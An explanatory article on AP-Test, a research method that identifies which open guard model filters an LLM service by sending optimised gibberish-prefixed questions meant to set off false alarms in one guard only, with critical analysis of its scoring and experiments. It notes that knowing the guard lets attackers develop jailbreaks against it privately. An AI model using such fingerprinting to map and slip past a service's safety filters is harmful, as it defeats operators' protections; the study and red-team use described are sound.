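# AP-Test: identifying which guardrail model protects an LLM service

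## Guard models and the problem of telling which one is in use

AP-Test is a method for finding out which safety filter protects a chatbot or similar service built on a large language model (LLM). The filter, called a guard model or guardrail, is a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe and blocks what it labels unsafe. Companies and research groups publish many guard models for anyone to download, and operators usually don't tell users which one they run. The tester has a copy of one guard model and wants to know whether someone else's service uses it, but can only send queries to that service. The name refers to adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to make a model err. AP-Test's prompts are optimised to make one guard, and ideally no other, label safe text unsafe.

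Ziqing Yang, Yixin Wu, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security developed AP-Test with Rui Wen of the Institute of Science Tokyo. They posted a preprint in February 2025 and prepared a version for the Trustworthy Agentic AI Workshop at AAAI 2026. The revised paper, *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), came out in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The guards it covers date from 2023 and 2024.

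### Where a refusal comes from

Developers have two broad ways of making an LLM service safer, which *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) calls alignment and moderation. Alignment trains the LLM further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, to make it more likely to decline harmful requests. Moderation leaves the LLM unchanged and adds a classifier that checks its input or output. Many services use both, since safety training alone often fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around it. Adding the guard model from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) to an LLM reduced the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

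An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the LLM, and an output guard checks the LLM's answer before it reaches the user. A service may have either or both. Adding an output guard to an input guard is useful because a cleverly worded prompt can pass the input guard and still draw a harmful answer out of the LLM.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, a harmless question that Rao and colleagues use to illustrate needless refusals. The input guard may react to the word "kill" and label the prompt unsafe, in which case the service returns a refusal and the LLM never receives the question. If the input guard lets the prompt through, the LLM may refuse because of its safety training. If the LLM answers, the output guard may label the answer unsafe, and the service then sends a refusal instead. The user gets a refusal in all three cases and has no direct way of telling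 which component caused it, which is the basic difficulty in studying a guard from outside.

### The guard models in the study and their lineage

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the oldest guard in the study. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe how they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the LLM's. It then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. The two kinds of check differ only in the wording of the instruction, so the same weights can serve as an input guard or an output guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 2 also gives one prompt for user input and another for the LLM's output.

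Anyone with Llama Guard's weights can also read the probability of that first word, which works as a graded score of how unsafe a text appears. A user of a service that runs Llama Guard sees only a refusal or an answer.

Llama Guard 2 and 3 were each built from a newer general-purpose LLM, not retrained from the first Llama Guard. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of safety evaluation, lists Llama 3 8B as the base of Llama Guard 2, and Meta's model card for *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists Llama 3.1 8B as the base of that model. Meta also released a 1B version of Llama Guard 3 and an 11B version that handles images, but the study used the 8B model.

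The two Aegis models from NVIDIA, by contrast, descend directly from the first Llama Guard. Ghosh and colleagues trained it further on 11,000 examples of their own, using low-rank adapters, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also replaced Meta's list of categories with a longer one, which includes a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous text. They trained Aegis Defensive to classify such text as unsafe and Aegis Permissive to classify it as safe. Some 3,500 cases in a dataset of about 26,000 are ambiguous, so the choice affects what users see.

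Aegis Defensive is also one of the four components of NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, a safety filter for a family of video-generating models. An operator who installs the Cosmos filter is therefore running a descendant of Meta's Llama Guard, two steps removed, perhaps without having thought about it.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners, judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal. Its training set has about 87,000 examples, many of them jailbreaks, because Rao and colleagues had found that earlier open guards did much worse on jailbreaks than on plainly worded requests. *ShieldGemma*, by Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024), presents three guards of different sizes built on Gemma 2 models. They detect sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech in user input and LLM output.

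The researchers chose WildGuard and the three Llama Guards as the models for AP-Test to identify. They used the Aegis and ShieldGemma models as the other guards a service might be running, along with GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM that they instructed to act as a guard.

Researchers in late 2026 mostly work with newer guard models. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as stand-ins for commercial guards whose internals are hidden. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems, also includes guards from these three makers, along with Llama Guard 4 and a guard from NVIDIA's Nemotron series. Some papers still use older models. *TRACE* evaluates the first three Llama Guards, and *PGuard* (2026) includes WildGuard among its baselines.

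*PGuard* also compares what it calls native safeguards, which take their safety signal from the protected LLM's internal workings and use no second model. A service protected only by a native safeguard has no separate guard for AP-Test to find.

### The identification task

Yang and colleagues define the task as deciding whether a service runs a candidate guard or a derivative of it, and whether it does so at the input stage or the output stage. A derivative is a guard made by training the candidate further. By this definition, the Aegis models are derivatives of Llama Guard, but Llama Guard 2 and 3 are not. A positive result therefore identifies only the candidate's family, so a service that tests positive for Llama Guard may be running an Aegis model.

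The tester has black-box access to the service, meaning that they can send queries and read answers but do not know which LLM is inside or whether there is any guard at all. They have white-box access to the candidate guard, meaning that they hold its weights and can run and analyse it at will. The method therefore concentrates on openly released guards. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by citing download counts from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which were 335,571 for Llama Guard 3 in March 2025 and more than a million for Aegis Permissive. They also argue that developers will often find it more practical to adapt an open guard than to build their own. The argument is plausible, but downloads are weak evidence of deployment, because researchers download these models too and an automated system can fetch the same file many times.

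AP-Test only checks whether a service uses one particular candidate guard. To identify an unknown guard, a tester has to go through a list of candidates. If the answer is no for all of them, the tester still cannot tell whether the service uses an unlisted guard or none.

Identifying a guard is different from detecting that one is present or copying its behaviour. Detection does not reveal which guard is in use. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, copied commercial systems by training substitute models to reproduce their decisions, which requires no guess about what is inside them. A tester who identifies the guard does not need to build a substitute, because the original is already on the tester's own computer.

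An attacker who knows which guard a service uses, and has its weights, can develop prompts against it in private and send the service only those that work. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks tailored to a known guard did better than attacks made without that knowledge. Red teams, whom an operator authorises to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can use the information in the same way. A guard's owner may also want to know whether someone is using the model without permission. The owner always has the weights, even if the guard was never released, and so meets the method's main requirement.

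### From fingerprinting LLMs to identifying guards

The idea behind AP-Test comes from work on LLM fingerprinting, which tries to determine which LLM a service runs, or whether a suspicious model descends from a protected one. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, distinguish two black-box approaches. The untargeted approach sends the same queries to several models and compares the style or content of their answers. The targeted approach uses a known model to prepare queries, each with a predetermined answer that only this model and its descendants should give, and then sends them to the suspicious model.

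AP-Test grew out of the targeted approach, particularly two methods from 2024. TRAP, by Martin Gubri and colleagues, asks for a random number and appends a string optimised to make one particular LLM give a number chosen in advance. Other LLMs still answer more or less at random. ProFLingo, by Heng Jin and colleagues, puts an optimised prefix before a simple question so that one LLM gives a specific wrong answer. AP-Test borrows the prefix and the simple questions from ProFLingo.

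A later fingerprinting method, *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), abandons the fixed queries of earlier work, partly because a service's guards may block them or alter the response. It instead generates harmless questions suited to the service's subject and compares the answers with those of 27 candidate LLMs. It ranked the right LLM first in 80.6% of cases. *AdaptPrint* tries to avoid interference from the guards that AP-Test is designed to identify.

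Most guards are LLMs with extra training, but Yang and colleagues give four reasons why LLM fingerprinting methods do not work on them without changes.

One is that a guard has only two possible verdicts. If an LLM produces a four-digit number that the tester chose beforehand, coincidence is unlikely, because the LLM could have produced thousands of other numbers. With only two verdicts, it is easy to optimise a prompt until a guard labels it unsafe, but the result is weak evidence of which guard is in use, because the same prompt may well set off several. Plainly harmful requests don't help either. Any competent guard should flag them, and the guards in the study have partly overlapping training data, since the Llama Guards, Aegis, WildGuard and ShieldGemma all draw on Anthropic's public collections of harmful requests and conversations. The tester needs text that only the candidate guard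 misclassifies. AP-Test looks for it by attaching optimised prefixes to harmless questions.

A refusal may also come from the LLM's own training or a second guard rather than the candidate, as the example of the Python process showed. A probe prompt must therefore avoid triggering any other safety mechanism in the service, and the tester cannot inspect those mechanisms.

The tester also does not know whether the guard operates at the input or output stage. An output guard checks the text the LLM writes, so a prompt that would trigger the candidate guard at the input stage may never reach it if the LLM just answers the question. To test an output guard, the tester has to get the LLM to repeat the probe text in its answer, and any change the LLM makes to that text may stop it from triggering the guard.

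Finally, the tester must decide what share of refusals is enough for a "yes", because the service will answer some probe prompts even when the candidate is present and refuse some when it is absent. TRAP and ProFLingo test their prompts on a collection of other LLMs and choose a cut-off that separates the known model from the rest. The cut-off then depends on which models were in the collection, and a service may contain a model unlike any of them. AP-Test uses only the candidate as a reference. It compares the service's refusal rate with the rate at which the candidate flags the same prompts when the tester queries it directly.

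## How AP-Test makes its prompts and reaches a verdict

AP-Test relies on false alarms. If a service refuses harmless text that only the candidate guard should flag as harmful, the most likely explanation is that the service runs that guard or a derivative of it.

Every guard model raises some false alarms in normal use. Meta warns that adding Llama Guard 3 to a service may increase refusals of harmless prompts, and reports a false positive rate of 5.7% on English prompts. At that rate, 50 harmless prompts would produce about three refusals, too few to identify the guard model. AP-Test therefore creates false alarms on purpose, by searching for harmless text that the candidate model flags as unsafe.

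### The probe prompts and the loss

Each probe prompt consists of a 32-token prefix and a harmless question, where a token is a word or part of one. For each candidate guard, Yang and colleagues optimised a separate prefix for each of ProFLingo's 50 questions, such as where the sun rises, giving every guard its own set of 50 probe prompts. The questions give the search a harmless starting point. In the ablations, prompts without the questions also set off other guards.

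A program looks for the prefix that gives the lowest value of a quantity called the loss:

L = L1 + αL2 + βL3

The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count. Yang and colleagues used α = 0.01 and β = 1000.

L1 is the cross-entropy, which here means minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the candidate guard gives to the verdict "unsafe". It falls as that probability rises, from 0.69 at 50% to 0.01 at 99%, so minimizing L1 favours prefixes that push the guard towards a false alarm.

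L2 is the logarithm of the probability of "safe", so minimizing it favors prefixes that make that verdict less likely. Yang and colleagues call L1 and L2 conceptually identical, but found that using both worked slightly better than using one. One possible reason is that L1 can barely fall further once "unsafe" reaches 99%, whereas L2 keeps falling without limit as "safe" becomes less likely. If the two probabilities sum to 1, then beyond about 99% further progress lowers the combined loss more through L2 than through L1, even though L2 has a small weight.

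L3 uses a different model, the safety scorer, which rates a text from 0 (no risk) to 1 (risk). The term is close to zero when the scorer rates the probe prompt as safe and grows with the rating. It favors prefixes that trigger the candidate while keeping the scorer's rating low.

Because L3 has a weight of 1000, a rating of 0.01 adds about 10 to the loss. L1 alone would reach 10 only if the candidate gave "unsafe" a probability of about one in 20,000. The search will therefore reject prefixes that the scorer rates as even slightly suspicious, including some that would have triggered the candidate. This is one reason some finished probe prompts fail on their own candidate.

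### One hate-speech detector in place of all other guards

Yang and colleagues introduce L3 to keep the probe prompt safe according to all other guards and safety-trained LLMs. They score this with a single hate-speech detector, which is also the default scorer in the published code, TrustAIRLab's *AP-Test*.

The detector comes from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Over four rounds, annotators wrote text intended to fool the current version of a classifier, and the researchers trained the next version on the results. The project produced 41,255 entries, each labelled "Hate" or "Not Hate". "Hate" means abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as religion, gender or ethnic origin.

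By that definition, neither bomb-making instructions nor advice on committing fraud is hate. Hate is only one of the 14 hazard categories that Llama Guard 3 covers. A prefix that hinted at weapons or drugs could set off several guards and still get a good rating from the scorer, because L3 doesn't penalise such hints. This is less likely because the question is harmless and the prefix is mostly gibberish, but a low L3 is direct evidence only about hate speech. A tester has to run the prompts on other guards to find out whether they get past them.

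### How the search finds a prefix

Text is awkward to optimise because it changes in whole tokens. A program can't adjust a token slightly and check whether that helped, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. AP-Test handles this with the greedy coordinate gradient method, modified with changes from ProFLingo. Andy Zou and colleagues published the unmodified method in 2023 as a way to jailbreak LLMs.

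The method uses the model's gradient to estimate how a change at each position in the prefix would affect the loss. It uses this estimate to select a limited number of promising replacements from the vocabulary, then computes the actual loss for a sample of them and keeps replacements that lower it. Yang and colleagues ran the search for 200 rounds. The tester needs white-box access to the candidate guard because calculating the gradient requires its weights.

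In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) restricted the search to tokens that are parts of words, so that the prefix would carry little meaning. They reasoned that a meaningful prefix might mislead even LLMs unrelated to the model under study. Their results support this. With greedy coordinate gradient and no such restriction, one unrelated LLM gave the chosen wrong answer to 16% of the questions. With their own method, no unrelated LLM did so for more than 4%. The same reasoning applies to guards, since a prefix that spelled out a threat would probably trigger most of them.

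The search took Jin and colleagues about an hour and a half on one GPU for each prompt, but the tester needs to do it only once per candidate. The tester can then send the same finished prompts as ordinary queries to any number of services.

Jin and colleagues also found that a prompt's success can depend on the template, the fixed text that a service puts around the user's message. Prompts made with an older search method and a single template succeeded 94% of the time with a similar template, but only 54% to 70% with others. Their own method optimises each prompt for two templates at once, and its success rate stayed above 90%. This matters for guards because the template of a model like Llama Guard includes the list of forbidden categories, which an operator can edit. Yang and colleagues ran all the guards with their default settings. If an operator has rewritten the list, the guard may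 react to fewer of the probe prompts, even though its weights are the same.

### The input test and the output test

For the input test, the tester sends the 50 probe prompts to the service as they are and counts the refusals. If the candidate is the input guard, it should block the prompts it flagged on the tester's computer. If it is not, most of the prompts should reach the LLM, which will answer the questions.

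For the output test, the tester asks the LLM to repeat each probe prompt. If the candidate is the output guard, it should block the answers that contain the repeated text.

The prefix depends on a particular sequence of fragments, so the test works only if the LLM copies it faithfully. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write five versions of the request to repeat, and tried them on Gemma 2 9B as a stand-in for the unknown LLM. They compared each copy with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of a text reappears in the same order. The five versions averaged between 0.884 and 0.956, and the researchers chose the best. Its average is high, but doesn't show how many prompts were copied exactly.

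The result also depends on which LLM does the copying. Yang and colleagues ran the output test for Llama Guard 3 on services that used WildGuard as their output guard. On AP-Test's scale, where 0 is no match and 1 is a full match, the service built on Llama 3.1 scored 0.12 and the one built on GPT-4o scored 0.01. They attribute the difference to information lost when the LLM repeats the text. Poor copying can hide the candidate guard, and this result suggests it may also produce text that another guard blocks.

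The tester runs the input test first. If it is positive, the candidate is in use and the procedure ends. An output test would add little, because the input guard would block most of the requests before the LLM could copy anything. If the input test is negative, the tester runs the output test. Refusals in this test probably come from the output guard, since the same prefixes have just passed the input stage. However, the request to repeat them is new text and could itself cause a refusal. The procedure takes 50 queries per candidate if the input test is positive and 100 if it is negative.

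A positive input test does not show whether the same guard also checks the LLM's answers. Yang and colleagues argue that this is not critical, because a tester who knows the guard is there can already use its weights to design attacks. That is reasonable from an attacker's point of view, but an auditor who needs to know whether a service checks its output at all would still need another way to find out.

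### The match score

Each test yields a refusal rate r, the share of the 50 probe prompts that the service refuses. This number is hard to interpret alone, because the candidate does not flag every probe prompt either. If it flags only two thirds of them when the tester queries it directly, then a service that runs it should also refuse about two thirds. Yang and colleagues therefore divide r by the candidate refusal rate r_t, the share that the candidate flags in direct queries. The result is the match score:

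MS = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ

Taking the smaller of r and r_t keeps the score at or below 1 when a service refuses more often than the candidate would. The exponent λ, which Yang and colleagues set to 2, lowers low ratios further, so a service that refuses half as often as the candidate scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

AP-Test reports the candidate as present if the match score is above 0.5. With λ = 2, this requires the ratio r / r_t to be greater than the square root of 0.5, or about 0.707, which means the service must refuse the probe prompts more than about 71% as often as the candidate flags them.

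Suppose the candidate flags 33 of its 50 probe prompts, so r_t = 0.66. In one experiment, a service with Llama Guard 3 as its input guard refused that guard's prompts at this rate. The table gives the outcome for different numbers of refusals.

| Refusals out of 50 | r | r / r_t | Match score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.004 | absent |
| 23 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | absent |
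| 24 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | present |
| 33 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | present |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.00 | present |

The row with two refusals corresponds to a service that ran WildGuard in the same experiment. The rows with 23 and 24 refusals show that a single refusal can change the verdict near the threshold, so a tester who gets a score near 0.5 would benefit from making more probe prompts and testing again.

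A match score of 0.53 does not mean a 53% chance that the candidate is present. Estimating that chance requires knowing how often services without the candidate refuse the same prompts, which the formula does not include. Yang and colleagues did not need a collection of other models to set the cut-off, but they chose both λ = 2 and the cut-off of 0.5 themselves, and the formula alone does not justify the cut-off. With λ = 1 and the same cut-off, 17 refusals would be enough for a positive verdict in the example, instead of 24.

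The score also doesn't show how well the probe prompts work. If the candidate flagged only 10 of its 50 prompts, eight refusals would count as a match, and a service might refuse eight prompts for unrelated reasons. A tester should therefore report r_t along with the score.

Yang and colleagues use the same r_t for the output test as for the input test, which may not be quite the right reference. Llama Guard receives a differently worded instruction when it checks an answer, so it could flag more or fewer of the copied prompts than it flags in direct queries, even if the LLM copies them perfectly.

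Using only the candidate as a reference may also make derivatives harder to recognise. After Jin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 800 additional examples, the share of their prompts that produced the chosen wrong answer fell from 96% to 62%. AP-Test's rule would give this result a score of 0.42 and a verdict of "absent". ProFLingo compares the model with unrelated LLMs, which reached at most 4%, so 62% is still strong evidence that the model derives from Llama 2 7B. The figures may not carry over to guards, because a derivative guard only has to repeat a one-word verdict, not a specific wrong answer. But they suggest that a fixed cut-off of 71% could miss a derivative whose refusal rate is far above that of any unrelated guard.

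### Services that refuse everything

Yang and colleagues' formula has a weakness that they do not discuss, shown in the last row of the table. A service that refuses every prompt has r = 1. The smaller of r and r_t is then always r_t, so the match score is 1.00 for every candidate. AP-Test would report WildGuard and all three Llama Guards as present in a service that might have no guard model.

Such a service may be working as intended. A bank's assistant may have instructions to decline anything unrelated to banking, so it will refuse to say where the sun rises. Another service may reject text that looks like gibberish, which would affect all probe prompts because of their prefixes. In the output test, an LLM that declines as a rule to repeat users' text would have the same effect. Any behavior that leads the service to refuse more than 71% of r_t is enough.

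Jin and colleagues write that, for their own method, a high response rate "in a single model alone is meaningless". Without unrelated models for comparison, a tester who uses AP-Test has to rule out other causes of refusal separately.

Control prompts would help rule out other reasons for a refusal. The tester could first send the 50 questions without their prefixes to check whether the service refuses them because of their subject. The tester could then send them with random fragments in front to check whether the service rejects gibberish. For the output test, the tester could ask the service to repeat ordinary sentences. If the service refuses the controls about as often as the probe prompts, the match score is not evidence for the candidate guardrail.

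Testing for several candidate guards provides another check. A gibberish filter would treat the probe prompts for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 much the same, but each set should trigger mainly its own guard. A score close to 1.00 for one candidate and close to zero for the others is therefore much better evidence than a single high score. If a service scores close to 1.00 for every candidate, it could be running several guards, but a general tendency to refuse is the simpler explanation.

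## Experiments on purpose-built services

Yang and colleagues tried AP-Test on services they built themselves, so they knew which guard, if any, each one used. Each service in the main experiments consisted of an LLM, either Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o, and at most one guard. For the input test, they built 11 services around each LLM. One had no guard, and the other ten each had a different one: WildGuard, the three Llama Guards, the two Aegis models, the three sizes of ShieldGemma, or GPT-4o with instructions to act as a guard. For the output test, they put the same guards after the LLM instead of in front of it. They tested every service for each of the four candidates, using that candidate's own 50 probe prompts.

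AP-Test gave the right verdict every time in both tests with both LLMs, for an accuracy of 1.00. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was also 1.00 in each case, meaning that every service with the candidate scored above every service without it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen service with the candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen service without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether a particular cut-off is in the right place.

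### How much evidence lies behind the accuracy figure

Each test produces 88 verdicts, one for every combination of four candidate guardrails, 11 services and two LLMs. The correct verdict was "present" in only 12 of them, six for each LLM. Of each six, WildGuard, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 account for one each, and Llama Guard accounts for three because the two Aegis models count as its derivatives.

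The number of independent results is smaller still. An input guard screens the prompt before it reaches the LLM, so its verdict doesn't depend on which LLM the service uses. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to services built on three different LLMs. WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 with each of the three LLMs. In the AP-Test study, too, the input scores for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are identical to two decimal places. Testing the second LLM shows that GPT-4o also answers the probe prompts instead of refusing them, but it adds no evidence about the guards. The input test therefore has 44 distinct verdicts, six of them positive.

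In four of those six, the candidate was compared with an identical copy of itself. An input guard with default settings receives the same text as the tester's copy and should flag the same prompts, so a score of 1.00 was almost guaranteed. Only the two Aegis results were really uncertain beforehand.

Many of the 38 negative verdicts were also easy. Twenty came from services with a ShieldGemma model, GPT-4o or nothing as the guard, which scored 0.00 for every candidate. Even if the guards had been drawn at random from those a tester might meet, 38 negatives without an error would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of nearly 8%, and six positives without a miss would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. The researchers picked the guards by hand, so error rates for guards outside the study may exceed these limits.

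### Scores for derivatives and unrelated guards

The match scores are more informative than the verdicts. Every candidate scored 1.00 on the services that ran it. The table lists all other pairs that scored at least 0.05 in either test.

| Candidate | Guard in the service | Input test, both LLMs | Output test, Llama 3.1 | Output test, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
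| Llama Guard | Aegis Defensive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard | Aegis Permissive | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard | WildGuard | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Aegis Defensive | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

In the input test, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are the easiest candidates to tell apart from the rest. No other guard scored above 0.00 on Llama Guard 3's prompts or above 0.05 on WildGuard's.

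Both Aegis models test positive for Llama Guard, as they should under the study's definition of the task. Aegis Defensive scores 1.00, the same as Llama Guard, so a tester who gets this result can identify the model family but not the specific model. Aegis Permissive scores 0.81 in the input test, meaning it refused about 90% as often as Llama Guard would. That is well above the required 71%, so the fixed cut-off did not cause AP-Test to miss these derivatives. However, both models come from the same parent and the same company, which trained them with the same light method on the same data. An operator who retrains a guard more heavily could produce a model that reacts to far fewer of the prompts. Yang and colleagues also did not try the Aegis models as candidates, so it is unknown whether a search could find prompts that trigger one of them but not Llama Guard.

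Llama Guard 3 caused most of the near misses, flagging more of the other candidates' prompts than any other unrelated guard did. Its base model is closely related to Llama Guard 2's, which might explain why its highest score is on that guard's prompts. But Llama Guard 2 scored no more than 0.01 on Llama Guard 3's prompts. Llama Guard 3 may simply flag strange text more readily, and control prompts with random fragments would test this.

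The score of 0.44 is the closest AP-Test came to a wrong verdict. At most three more refusals out of 50 would have pushed it over the cut-off, and the tester would have concluded that the service ran Llama Guard 2. The same pair scored only 0.22 in the input test. Yang and colleagues cite the increase as a sign that the output test is harder, but do not explain it. Imperfect copying by the LLM is not an obvious cause, because the score was almost as high with GPT-4o, which seems to copy better than Llama 3.1. Other possible causes are the guard's different instruction for checking answers and the request to repeat the text.

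### The choice of λ

Yang and colleagues conclude from the AUC of 1.00 that the method's performance is not sensitive to the cut-off. This is fair for the input test. The highest score for a service without the candidate was 0.22, and the lowest for a service with the candidate or a derivative was 0.81, so any cut-off between them would have produced the same verdicts. But in the output test the corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.92, and the cut-off of 0.5 is only 0.06 above the lower score.

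The gap also depends on the exponent λ, which is 2 in all the published scores. With λ = 1, the score would be the ratio of the two refusal rates. No version of the paper gives these scores, but they are the square roots of the scores in Yang and colleagues' preprint.

Llama Guard 2's score then rises from 0.44 to 0.66 on the Llama Guard 3 service and from 0.42 to 0.65 on the GPT-4o service. Llama Guard's scores on the same two services rise from 0.30 and 0.32 to 0.55 and 0.57. All four are above 0.5, so AP-Test would report guards that are not there. It would get 84 of the 88 verdicts right in the output test, or about 95%, instead of all 88. The input test would still be perfect, because the highest score for an absent guard rises only from 0.22 to 0.47. The AUC would stay at 1.00 in both tests, since taking square roots doesn't change the order of the scores.

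A cut-off of 0.5 with λ = 1 is the same rule as a cut-off of 0.25 with λ = 2. The output test therefore worked on these services with a required ratio of 71% and would have failed on some of them with 50%. Yang and colleagues did not test their rule on guards outside the original ten, so some of the perfect accuracy may come from a λ that happens to suit this set.

### Services with guards at both stages

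To test guards at both stages together, Yang and colleagues built 36 services on Llama 3.1, one for each pairing of an input-stage option with an output-stage option. The six options at each stage were WildGuard, the three Llama Guards, ShieldGemma 2B and no guard. Llama Guard 3 was the only candidate, and accuracy was again 1.00 in both tests.

As expected, the input test score was 1.00 for the six services with Llama Guard 3 at the input stage and 0.00 for the other 30. Five of those 30 had Llama Guard 3 only at the output stage, where it did not block the LLM's answer because both the question and the answer were harmless.

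The output test results are harder to explain. The score was 1.00 whenever Llama Guard 3 was the output guard and between 0.00 and 0.12 whenever it was not, regardless of the input guard. Even a service with Llama Guard 3 at the input stage and no output guard scored 0.00. A high score would have been more natural there, because the request to repeat contains the whole probe prompt and the guard that the prompt targets receives it first. In their preprint, Yang and colleagues argue that the probe prompts would have difficulty reaching the output stage when the candidate is the input guard. Neither the preprint nor the later versions explain why the refusals are missing.

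Perhaps the request to repeat stops the prefix from working on the input guard. The search optimised each prefix for the start of a message, and the request puts other words in front of it. Jin and colleagues found that adversarial prompts against LLMs can lose much of their effect when the surrounding text changes. Or the researchers may have counted only the output guard's refusals, which they could do in their own services but an outside tester could not.

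A remark in the preprint favors the first explanation. Yang and colleagues report that the refusal rate rose slightly when Llama Guard 2 was the input guard and Llama Guard 3 the output guard, because Llama Guard 2 refused some of the requests. The count must therefore have included input-stage refusals, at least in that case. Anyone with Llama Guard 3's weights could settle the question by running it on the complete requests and counting how many it flags.

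Auditors would benefit from knowing whether the request to repeat neutralizes the prefixes at the input stage. A positive input test doesn't show whether the same guard also checks the service's answers. If the request does neutralize the prefixes, auditors could use the output test to find out, and would have no reason to skip it.

### Ablations

Yang and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the method to see which matter. They ran all these ablations with the input test for Llama Guard 3 on the 11 services built on Llama 3.1, and reported refusal rates instead of match scores.

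Without L3, the term meant to keep the probe prompts from triggering other guards, the service with Llama Guard 3 refused all the prompts, but the service with WildGuard also refused 86% of them. The candidate refusal rate was 0.98, so WildGuard's match score would be (0.86 / 0.98)², or 0.77, and AP-Test would wrongly report Llama Guard 3. With L3 at its usual weight, the service with Llama Guard 3 refused 66% and the service with WildGuard refused 4%. L3 thus made the prompts more specific to Llama Guard 3 but reduced that service's refusals by about a third.

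This is good evidence that a hate-speech detector can help keep WildGuard from refusing Llama Guard 3's prompts, although WildGuard detects much more than hate speech. The evidence is weaker for the other guards. Aegis Permissive, the ShieldGemma models and GPT-4o refused none of those prompts at any weight of L3, including zero, so they would have been easy to tell apart from Llama Guard 3 without L3.

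The case for L2, the smaller of the two terms that push the candidate towards a false alarm, is weaker. Yang and colleagues report that L2 raised the refusal rate from 0.72 to 0.84 for the service with Llama Guard 3, and to 0.04 for the one with Aegis Defensive. But the prompts made with the usual weights reached only 0.66, below both Llama Guard 3 figures, so it is difficult to say how much L2 contributes at its usual small weight.

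The harmless questions were essential. The table shows how often four services refused prompts with different questions and with no question.

| Questions behind the prefixes | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| ProFLingo's 50 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 from Alpaca | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 written by GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

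Without the questions, the services with WildGuard and Llama Guard refused more often than the one with Llama Guard 3. With 0.92 as the reference rate, the other three guards all score above 0.7, so AP-Test would report Llama Guard 3 in all of these services. The choice of questions matters much less than including them. Fifty random entries from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training LLMs, and fifty new questions from GPT-5.2 each worked about as well as the original questions.

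A tester who stopped the search when the loss stopped improving would get noticeably worse prompts. The loss levelled off after about 50 rounds, but the refusal rate of the service with Llama Guard 3 kept rising and reached 62% by round 160, while the rate with WildGuard fell.

Llama Guard 3 is a favourable choice for these experiments because no other guard scored above 0.00 on its prompts in the main input test. Llama Guard 2's prompts have a much smaller margin. A change that is harmless for Llama Guard 3's prompts could cause wrong verdicts with Llama Guard 2's, and the ablations do not cover that case.

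### Conditions outside the experiments

Yang and colleagues did not test a live commercial service. An operator may give the LLM long instructions, rewrite the user's message before the guard reads it, or run several filters in a row, and any of these could change how the service responds to the probe prompts. Zhang and colleagues also point out that researchers who run a guard themselves know exactly what text it returns when it blocks something. An outsider doesn't know this text, and *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) addresses the separate problem of telling a guard's refusals from the LLM's.

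The study covers only guards that are models. Yang and colleagues leave rule-based filters and external moderation systems to future work, and they say that identifying a fully proprietary guard is a separate, harder problem. Their preprint lists the Perspective API, an online moderation tool, as an eleventh guard but reports no scores for it. The later versions count ten guards. All four candidates were open models. The owner of an unreleased guard could run AP-Test in the same way, but the experiments don't include such a case.

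None of the services was designed to resist identification, so the results do not show how well the method would work against an operator who filters out gibberish or retrains the guard on prompts of this type.

Yang and colleagues published the programs for the search and the evaluation, but not the full checkpoints, the large logs or the auxiliary experiments. Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores has to generate new probe prompts first.

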